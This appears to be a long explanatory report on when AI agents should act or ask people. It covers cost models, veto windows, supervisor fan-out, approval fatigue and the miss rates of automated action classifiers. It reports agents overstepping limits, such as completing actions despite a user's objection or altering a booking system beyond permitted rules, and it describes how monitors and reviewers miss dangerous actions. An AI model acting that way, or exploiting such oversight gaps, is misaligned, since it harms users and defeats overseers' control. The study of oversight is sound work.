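Suppose the agent puts the probability of a real attack at 0.6. The other figures, also invented, are in thousands of dollars. Disconnecting the server over a false alarm costs 40, mostly because staff go unpaid. A real attack does 5 of damage for every minute the server stays connected. The analyst gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and missing a real attack costs a further 200. If the analyst takes t minutes to answer, the expected costs are:

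Acting at once: 0.4 × 40 = 16

Asking: (0.6 × 5 × t) + (0.6 × 0.05 × 200) + (0.4 × 0.05 × 40) = 3t + 6.8

Asking leads to losses from damage during the wait, attacks that the analyst dismisses and false alarms that the analyst confirms. If the answer takes two minutes, these losses total 12.8 and asking is the better choice. If it takes 12 minutes, they total 42.8 and the agent should act. The break-even point is 3.1 minutes, or 2.7 if interrupting the analyst's other work adds a loss of 1.

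The result depends heavily on whether the company can undo a mistake. If it can reverse a wrongful disconnection for 5, acting costs only 2. Asking would then cost about 6 even if the analyst answered instantly, because the analyst would still miss some attacks. The agent should therefore disconnect the server and let the analyst review the decision afterwards. But the analyst has to reconnect the server before it is due to send the wages. At 02:40 there are more than three hours left to do that. At 05:55 a false alarm would cost 40 again, so the agent should ask if it can expect an answer in two minutes.

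In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent that lacks a piece of information can search the records itself, ask a person, or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first. Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the company has a record of the new backup software, and an 80% chance that a search finds the record if it exists. The first search succeeds 40% of the time, but after one failure the second has only a 13% chance of succeeding. The payroll agent would do well to ask immediately and search while it waits.

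In 864 simulated cases, Wang and colleagues' policy cost 18% to 31% less on average than three common rules for deciding when to ask. But they assume that the agent knows the probabilities and that people always answer correctly. In the payroll case, when the answer takes two minutes, the analyst's errors make up more than half the cost of asking.

### Planning for no answer

An agent that chooses only once between acting and asking can get stuck if the person doesn't reply. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe this problem in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*. They built a software assistant called Friday for each member of their research group at the University of Southern California, to handle things like whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The first version learned from its user's past answers when to decide and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited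 indefinitely for a reply, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room with no news.

The researchers then had Friday act on its own if it got no answer within five minutes. Pynadath's Friday cancelled the weekly research meeting because the time limit forced it to choose. Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Another person's Friday postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

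Their solution was to plan a sequence in advance, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. In their notation, H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide and then passes the decision to the agent. The letter D stands for a step that buys time, such as moving a meeting back by 15 minutes. If the agent asks and then takes the decision back at time T, the expected value of the strategy is

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q_H − W(t)] dt + ∫_T^∞ P(t) dt × [Q_A − W(T)]

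where P(t) describes how likely the human is to answer at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the cost of having waited until t. The first integral covers answers that arrive in time, and the second covers the cases where the agent has to decide.

The payroll company can do a simpler version. Suppose the analyst is at the desk four times in five and answers in 2 minutes, and is otherwise away and takes 12 minutes. The agent can also suspend the administrator's account while it waits, which costs 1 and cuts the damage of a real attack from 5 a minute to 1 a minute.

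| Strategy | Analyst at desk | Analyst away | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Ask and wait | 12.8 | 42.8 | 18.8 |
| Ask, then act if there is no answer after two minutes | 12.8 | 22 | 14.6 |
| Suspend the account, ask and wait | 9 | 15 | 10.2 |
| Suspend the account, ask, then act after two minutes | 9 | 18.2 | 10.8 |

Asking with a time limit is better than either single choice, and slowing the damage first is better still. If nobody answers once the damage has slowed, the agent should wait the full 12 minutes instead of acting after two.

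Scerri and colleagues derive a general rule that an agent should take a decision back from a human when the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the human's judgement. If the harm grows at a steady rate and the chance of an answer in the next minute never changes, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting. A time limit makes sense when the harm grows at an increasing rate, or when silence is a sign that nobody is there.

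The new version of Friday recalculated its strategy as circumstances changed. It ran for about ten users from June to December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings. The researchers report that it never repeated the earlier blunders, and that its remaining mistakes were typically to ask a few minutes too soon. This is a before-and-after account by the people who built and used the system. They note that some users started arriving a minute or two early for meetings, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed them.

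### Veto windows and silence

In the same notation, a veto window is H(T)A with the action already chosen, and the action goes ahead if the human stays silent. Designers can also treat silence as refusal. The agent system described in *Right to History* (2026) treats an approval request that times out as rejected. Lecture slides from UT Austin similarly tell programmers never to treat an operator's unavailability as implied permission. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that agents stall indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable unless there is a time limit or someone else to ask.

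Treating silence as refusal works well when doing nothing is safe. An agent that wants to delete old backups can wait until morning. But leaving the payroll server connected all night has an expected cost of at least 120 (0.6 × 200), against 16 for disconnecting it. The company should let the agent act if the window closes without a reply. The agent's authority would then come from limits that managers approved in advance, not from the analyst's silence. That authority should lapse if the facts change, as an approval does in the UT Austin slides when the situation no longer matches what the reviewer saw. If the agent finds a record of new backup software during the window, it should cancel the countdown and send a new request.

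A veto also has to take effect. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes incidents in which an agent received the user's objection but still completed a consequential action without pausing for approval. The software check on the disconnect command should therefore also hold the command until the window closes, and discard it if the analyst cancels.

People may not use the veto when they should. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones with one of four kinds of computer support. For three participants, the computer armed and fired the weapons after giving them up to 30 seconds to cancel. Participants sometimes learned by chat message that a target had been withdrawn, and they then had to prevent the attack. Those with the veto destroyed more withdrawn targets than those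 with the two intermediate kinds of support, which Cummings and Mitchell interpret as evidence of automation bias. But participants who fired manually also destroyed more withdrawn targets than the two intermediate groups, and the differences were not statistically significant. Workload had a clearer effect, since seven of the eight mistaken attacks happened in the busier sessions.

Experts also find it hard to judge when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods asked four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher to work through imagined incidents in a future system where aircraft choose their own routes and controllers handle only exceptions. In one incident, an aircraft lost radio contact near a stream of crossing traffic. The controllers considered taking control of all the incoming aircraft, then only the nearest ones, then just issuing a warning,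 and found objections to each. They could not easily justify intervening early because they did not know what the silent aircraft would do, but waiting to find out would leave too little time to help.

The group had no time limit, so the exercise shows how hard the judgement is even without the pressure of a real emergency. An analyst who has five minutes to veto an action faces the same dilemma, because there may be no good reason to cancel at first, and waiting may leave no time to look for one.

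### When asking more makes people less reliable

The payroll calculation assumed that the analyst errs 5% of the time at any hour. If the error rate is e and the answer takes two minutes, asking costs 6 + 136e, and acting at once becomes cheaper when e passes about 7%. A few dozen trivial questions earlier in the shift might raise the error rate that far, and the problem grows when several agents share one analyst.

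Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that an agent can therefore become less safe by referring more of its actions to a person. In Turan's model, a reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, each review lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, half at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

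Turan applied the model to 125 possible actions by a coding agent, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan had labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, and the simulated reviewer saw only the actions that scored at or above a threshold. A high threshold lets dangerous actions through without review, while a low one tires the reviewer.

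| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to refer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Attackers can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. In another simulation, Turan hid one malicious action among harmless ones and gave the reviewer a capacity of 25. When the agent referred 88% of the harmless actions, the malicious one had a 40% chance of approval with only 50 harmless actions present. When the agent referred 26%, the reviewer stayed reliable until there were about 100 harmless actions. An intruder at the payroll company could set off dozens of harmless alerts before starting the ransomware. Referring fewer actions helps only if the agent still refers the malicious one.

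Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumed fatigue curve, which nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer never recovers, although a real one could take a break. The labels are one person's judgement, and risk ratings from three language-model personas standing in for human reviewers agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Even in the best result, 22% of dangerous actions get through. The model gives good reason to take into account the attention each referral uses, but it does not justify referring 64% of actions, or any other particular share. Those numbers would have to come from measurements of how people approve real requests.

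The idea of a tiring reviewer comes from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. They trained a system to decide whether an AI or a human expert should classify each image, based partly on how many the expert had already seen. It outperformed systems that assumed the expert's accuracy was constant, though here too the expert was simulated. The simulated expert also warms up before tiring; in one version, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% over the first few cases, then falls towards 70%. If real analysts behave like this, asking them too rarely could also make them less accurate, and they might answer the first question after a quiet night less well than the fifth.

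### Can the agent's probability be trusted?

All of these calculations depend on the agent's estimate that an attack is real. With the original costs, acting beats asking when that probability is above

38 / (5t + 48)

which is 0.66 for a two-minute answer and 0.35 for a 12-minute one. An agent that can expect an answer in two minutes should therefore ask at 0.6 and act at 0.7, so a small error in the estimate can change the decision.

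A large error in the agent's reported probability can lead to bad decisions. Suppose the agent reports a 0.9 probability of a real attack for a type of alert that is real only 20% of the time. It will act every time, at an average cost of 32, compared with 5.6 for asking. Security teams have particular reason to worry about such errors because most of their alerts are harmless.

The agent's probabilities are calibrated if about six in ten of the cases it rates at 0.6 turn out to be attacks. The company can check this against its records, but it will have few real attacks on payroll servers to learn from. Acting early can also remove the evidence because, as Dekker and Woods point out, when a supervisor steps in before a problem develops, nobody finds out whether it would have developed. Someone at the company therefore needs to investigate every disconnection, including those that seem to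 have worked.

There is also evidence that agents fail to revise mistaken beliefs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The study covers only failures, so it can't show how often agents are wrong overall, and a language model annotated the runs. Still, it is a reason to distrust an agent's probability estimate that stays at 0.6 after the agent finds the backup software's installation record.

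The same study complicates the case for acting first and undoing mistakes later. Restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated. Similarly, if the analyst reconnects the payroll server without correcting the agent's belief, the agent may disconnect it again.

Passing the probability on to the analyst may not help much on a busy night. In the drone experiment, one kind of support warned participants when they were going to have too much to do. Warnings about the next five minutes were much more reliable than those about 10 to 15 minutes ahead, but under pressure participants treated them all as equally likely to come true.

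A company that can't verify its agent's probabilities can set rules that apply regardless of them. Some of Friday's users barred their agents from moving meetings to lunchtime, and a user could also forbid an agent to act alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. The payroll company could let its agent suspend a suspicious account at any hour, but forbid it to disconnect the payroll server without approval between 05:30 and 06:00. A false alarm is hardest to undo in that half hour, and the company can make sure someone is awake to answer.

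## How many machines can one person supervise?

An analyst who is awake at 05:30 may still be too busy with other agents' questions to answer the payroll agent. The number of machines one person can supervise effectively at once is called the *fan-out*. Roboticists have a simple formula for it, which gives an upper limit rather than a safe number.

### Neglect time and interaction time

A robot's performance tends to decline once its user turns to something else. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich define *neglect time* as how long its performance takes to fall below an acceptable minimum. *Interaction time* is how long the user then needs to get the robot working properly again, though they treat it more broadly as effort.

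One robot therefore goes through a cycle that lasts for the neglect time (NT) plus the interaction time (IT), and it occupies the person only for the second part. Its share of the person's attention is IT / (NT + IT). The fan-out is the number of such shares that fit into the person's whole attention:

FO = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1

Suppose the payroll company's agents can each investigate alerts for 20 minutes before needing the analyst for 4 minutes. The fan-out is 20 / 4 + 1 = 6. While the analyst helps one agent, the other five keep working, and the analyst finishes with the sixth just as the first needs help again.

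A longer neglect time is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen it just by slowing the robot down. A robot instructed in formal logic might run unattended for hours, but writing the instructions could use up all the time saved. Interaction time also tends to grow with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. Robots that share a small space also get in each other's way.

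### Time spent waiting

The formula assumes that a machine gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time it spends waiting (WT):

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

With two minutes of waiting, the company's answer falls from 6 to 4.3, or four agents in practice.

A machine may wait because the person is busy with another one, or because the person hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of waiting in the drone experiment that also tested the 30-second veto. Machines waited an average of 35 seconds because of queues and 264 seconds because of unnoticed problems. Accounting for waiting reduced the estimated fan-out in the busier sessions by 36% to 67%, depending on the kind of computer support. The reduction was smallest for participants whose computer fired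 unless they vetoed it, so a high level of automation lessened the problem but didn't remove it.

These figures are rough, partly because only three people used each kind of support. The researchers also counted a problem as unnoticed whenever the participant was not visibly doing anything else, which would include someone thinking quietly about what to do. The formula also counts queueing time twice, because while one machine waits in a queue, the person is working on another machine, and the formula already includes that time.

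The analyst's workload is another reason to choose four agents. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Four agents would keep the analyst busy for 67% of the 24-minute cycle, five for 83%, and six for 100%.

### When every machine asks at once

Even four agents may be too many for one analyst during an attack. Suppose ransomware reaches four servers at once, and each of the four agents needs the analyst for four minutes. If nothing else happens that night, the analyst is busy for 16 minutes of an eight-hour shift, or about 3% of the time. But the fourth agent gets its answer only after 16 minutes. At the $5,000 a minute assumed earlier, the attack on that server has done $80,000 of damage by then.

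Something similar happened to Waymo's driverless taxis during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but a spike in requests created a backlog that delayed some answers and added to the congestion. At a later hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that at least three cars had hindered emergency services and that an ambulance had been delayed by 40 minutes. The surge had also slowed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach the company.

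The outage exposed another weakness in the formula, which treats each machine as independent. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that stalled taxis were blocking other taxis, so assistants might have to free them in a particular order. Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the waiting-time model, said the outage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

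### A hundred robots

The highest figure from a field trial comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme that sent swarms of drones and ground robots into mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can, based on OFFSET's final exercise at a US Army site in November 2021.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and mostly gave orders to groups of vehicles, such as an order to survey a certain building. Software then chose suitable vehicles nearby, which planned their own routes and flew home when finished. The commander could also launch a plan the team had already prepared.

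The researchers estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. They classed 377 of 12,181 estimates, about 3%, as overload. The share rose to 16% during a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, when the commander launched 74 vehicles as quickly as possible. The longest spell of overload lasted over four minutes and came the next day, when the radio network was failing and the commander was struggling to get orders through to a few dozen simulated vehicles.

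Controlling vehicles one at a time was also hard. One commander felt "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to choose the vehicles. In one session, the launch area held real drones that had to stay on the ground, and picking one by mistake could have endangered the crew there.

The trial is good evidence that one person can direct about a hundred robots in groups, at least if that person is an expert. There were only two commanders, and both had helped build the system and used it for several hours a week. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger in the field and ran the software that passed on the orders. Some of the vehicles were simulated, including 30 that the team added on the day of the demonstration. Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload, which is different from how many of the robots' mistakes they caught.

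### Three thousand cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The assistants answer questions that the cars send rather than monitoring them continuously, and a car can reject their advice. An assistant who tried to watch 43 cars in turn would see each for about a second and a half per minute.

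The fleet provides over 400,000 rides a week, which leaves less than two minutes of assistants' time per ride, including time spent waiting for a question. Nobody outside the company can calculate fan-out from this, because that also requires knowing how many cars are on the road at once, how often they request help and how long an answer takes. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their assistants intervene, and all seven refused to say.

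Answering questions also carries risks. The Markey report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information, which the car could have rejected.

Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three driverless cars, according to Human Progress, though they have since loosened the rule. They were worried about taxi drivers' jobs as well as safety, so the ratio is weak evidence of how many cars one person can supervise.

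### Oversight saturation

Neglect time is harder to measure for AI agents than for most robots. A robot that gets stuck usually stops moving, while an agent may keep producing plausible work long after it makes a mistake. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar problem in a robot that quickly approaches its target while driving into a dead end. Likewise, an agent that clears alerts quickly may have misread the first one and applied the same reasoning to the rest.

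The "time horizons" that the evaluator METR publishes are unsuitable as neglect times. They measure a task's length by how long it takes a human professional, and an agent might finish an hour-long task in five minutes. A chart of them in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) shows the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, so one attempt in five at a task of that length would fail.

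The same framework, which the Australian government commissioned and published in August, warns of oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene". Oversight is saturated when agents make decisions faster than people can examine them. At four minutes per decision, the analyst can examine 15 an hour. If six agents each make five decisions an hour, 15 of the 30 go unexamined. With twelve agents, 45 of the 60 do, because the analyst has no time for the added decisions.

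The company can pause some of its own agents, but not a supplier's, while the analyst catches up. Reid and colleagues find that controls become harder for an organisation to apply as its agents deal with those of other organisations.

A single agent may take up all of its user's capacity to supervise. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents already produce steps and outputs faster than people can meaningfully review them. They cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Shortcuts like these reduce interaction time, so the formula gives a higher fan-out for people who check less.

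Few studies have measured people running several AI agents at once. In the browser-agent study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants ran three tasks at once, but nobody did the same tasks one at a time for comparison. Olsen and Goodrich's method for robots would also work for AI agents. Researchers would keep adding agents until the results stopped improving. They would have to count the errors that people let through, because otherwise a careless supervisor would appear to have a large fan-out.

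### Supervising more by checking less

A company that wants more agents per analyst can have the analyst check only a sample of the agents' decisions. Suppose the analyst reviews a random 10% of the alerts that the agents have closed. If a faulty rule has affected 30 of the closed alerts, there is a 96% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. A single wrongly closed alert has only a 10% chance of being included, however serious it is. Sampling also finds mistakes only after the agents have made them. It is a reasonable way to look for recurring faults in routine work, but it gives poor protection to something like the payroll server.

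Another agent could check every decision and pass the doubtful ones to the analyst. How well this works depends on whether the two agents make the same mistakes. If the first agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions and the supervising agent misses one in ten, five get through. But if half of the mistakes come from an incomplete log that the supervising agent also relies on, it may miss all 25 of those, plus two or three of the others. A supervising agent with its own source of data would therefore be more useful than a second copy of the first agent. Adding a supervising agent also puts the analyst further from the evidence. Mitchell and colleagues warn that exchanges between planning, acting and evaluating agents can obscure critical information before anyone sees the result.

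The OFFSET commanders coped by treating many machines as one. This is easiest when the machines are interchangeable. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an Australian Army article, gives the example of drones mapping a large area, where the others can take over if one drops out. The supervisor gives up detailed control, and one bad order can misdirect the whole group.

Requests about servers with different jobs can still have a common cause. When four agents report the same kind of file changes within a minute, the company's software could combine their requests into one. The analyst would then only have to check once whether the cause is ransomware or new backup software, which might take four minutes instead of 16. If the analyst gets it wrong, the mistake affects all four servers. The payroll server should probably still have its own request, since it is the only one that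 has to send the wages at six.

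## Does it work to have a person approve each action?

A separate request to take the payroll server offline protects wages only if the analyst reads it and refuses when the agent is wrong. There is a good case for asking first, because a refusal prevents the harm, whereas someone who reads the log an hour later can only repair it. If staff go unpaid, the company also knows who is responsible for letting the agent take the server offline. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends a preview, confirmation or explicit approval for most high-impact actions, and accepts a log and a later check for low-risk ones.

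In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes outside the permitted period. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo this. A prompt before that step would have given the user a chance to refuse. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, responded by recommending that people keep a human in the loop to review, approve and monitor what agents do. The prompt has to come before any irreversible action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking afterwards as "notification rather than control".

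The best evidence on how people handle such prompts comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer.

### How developers use the prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file, though users could switch the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

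Anthropic thinks these users have moved from approving each action in advance (in the loop) to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary (on the loop). It takes the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is possible, but the numbers are weak evidence for it. People who no longer approve commands in advance don't catch mistakes at that stage, so they have more left to interrupt. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks. About 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data can't show how many of the 91% of turns that weren't interrupted should have been.

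Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers said they rarely watched an agent while it worked. Instead, they set limits and drafted a plan with the agent beforehand, or reviewed the finished code afterwards. One approved every line because colleagues would rely on someone knowing how the code worked. Another had reviewed every line of a feature in a programming language they had not known a month before, and thought the lines "looked legit". Most of the developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, and they usually gave agents small tasks that left little to watch.

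Anthropic attributes the growth in auto-approval partly to accumulating trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. A survey of 16 people in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) supports this warning. Only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. After enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue.

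The prompts are also part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of file trouble with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

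### One dangerous command

Most commands are harmless, so a low refusal rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Measuring how well people review requires planting a command they should refuse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes such an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw one permission prompt whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

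The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier, a separate AI model that checks an agent's actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but five in six testers missed the command even early on, when they had seen few prompts, so asking them less often would not have made them reliable. They also added almost nothing to the classifier. It blocked 937 commands, including 800 that testers approved, and requiring tester approval as well would have stopped only six more.

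The testers were not working on their own projects, though, and had nothing of their own to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful or convinced them that nothing on the screen could do real damage. Anthropic also sells the product and gains if people accept fewer interruptions. It reports that business users who adopted the automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes.

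Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action (at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database) that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Many actions in manual mode may also have run without approval, because by June about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands skip the prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything.

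### Plans and commands

Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, but 39% of the plans the agent presents. Plans may deserve rejection more often. Users can also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans they catch. Still, the same people who approve nearly all commands are willing to disagree with the agent when they see a reason to.

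*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) offers a likely reason. Among the approval systems it compares, abstract plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer the most information. Most prompts in real products show a single line of raw command, which gives the least. Users also see a plan while the choice is still open, and it concerns matters they know about. Anthropic's February figures fit this. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation.

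The plan is the main place to review what an agent intends to do. A payroll analyst is well placed to notice that "disconnect the server, then copy the wages file" has the steps in the wrong order. But an agent can carry out a sound plan incorrectly. An analyst who approves a plan to isolate the infected server cannot see that the agent will later type the name of a healthy one. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent then did, an assumption that lets such mistakes go unnoticed.

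Another weakness of approving commands one at a time is that steps that are harmless alone can cause harm together. Suspending the administrator's account and disconnecting the server may each be sensible, but doing both could leave nobody on shift able to reconnect the server. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a prompt designed for this problem, which links the new action to earlier ones and explains their combined consequences.

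### Work that looks finished

People might do better when they can take their time and test the result. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, meaning it passed the supplied checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants were told that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

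They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), although they went beyond the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 cases. When they missed a defect, it was usually because of what they chose to test. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

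In 23 cases participants did only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In another 40 they tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Participants did not see what the evidence meant in five of those 35 cases. They recognised the defect in the other 30 and fixed it in 26. Other kinds of checking led to two more fixes.

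Participants usually didn't realize they had failed. They rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 defects they left in place. They spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), though some of the extra time must have gone to fixing it. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, but these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

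Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is a hint at most. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions turned out. Practice could explain some of the rise. Even so, the payroll company could easily tell its analysts what happened after each approval, which many of them would otherwise never learn.

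These results weaken the argument about responsibility as well as the one about prevention. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that leaving the final approval to the user does not establish meaningful responsibility. The company can blame the analyst whose name is on the approval, but the analyst may have understood the action no better than the finance director who was asleep.

Better displays have not yet solved the problem. A display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built for a browser agent made people more confident in wrong answers but hardly more accurate. People who noticed a problem sometimes still failed to get the right answer. In the first study, the agent guessed a child's ticket price six times, and three participants noticed, but none of the three got to the right total. Several participants also wanted to propose alternatives at approval prompts, which only let them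 accept or reject. The payroll analyst would need the same option to answer "copy the wages file first".

### What an automated checker misses

In Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier checks only the agent's riskier actions, so the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. A fast filter first makes a yes-or-no decision, erring towards blocking. If it flags the action, a slower stage reasons about whether to block it. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot sway it with a plausible justification, as it might sway a person.

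When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and that about 7% of conversations are interrupted at least once.

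Anthropic has published several miss rates for its classifier, from different versions and tests:

| What the classifier had to stop | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| The 1,053 commands planted in the August experiment | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent exceeded what its user wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Artificial attacks devised with Apollo Research, a safety company | 12%, then 7% after improvements |

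The 17% comes from the most realistic test, but it is based on about nine misses. The attacks in the last row were built to find weaknesses, so their miss rate is not an estimate of the rate in ordinary use.

A stricter setting would miss fewer actions that should be blocked. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 real actions, but it also wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, compared with 0.4% for the two stages together. In Anthropic's sample of 10,000 ordinary actions, that is about 850 wrongful blocks instead of about 40. A developer would find the stricter setting intolerable, but a company might accept it for the few commands that can take payroll offline.

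In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Someone who asks an agent to tidy up their work may not have agreed to delete its history. Consent is hard to infer because it depends on what the user meant, and often only the user knows that. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when it has too little information about the environment. An automated checker has no access to what an engineer mentioned at lunch, and it can't accept the consequences on the company's behalf if wages are paid late.

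An automatic approver may also have too little information about what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two test tasks in which Claude Code's automatic mode allowed a command that the user had requested but that also destroyed data. A person who saw only the command would probably have allowed it too. The paper proposes running the command first in a closed copy of the system and giving the approver a short report of what changed. In both tasks, the report revealed the damage. Such a report would also suit a human approver, who could read it in far less time than a full trace.

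### Which actions need a person

ASD's August advice that a human should review and approve what agents do appears to contradict Anthropic's change of default. Anthropic argued in February that a requirement to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", and in August it began switching users to the automatic mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in this mode by 12 November.

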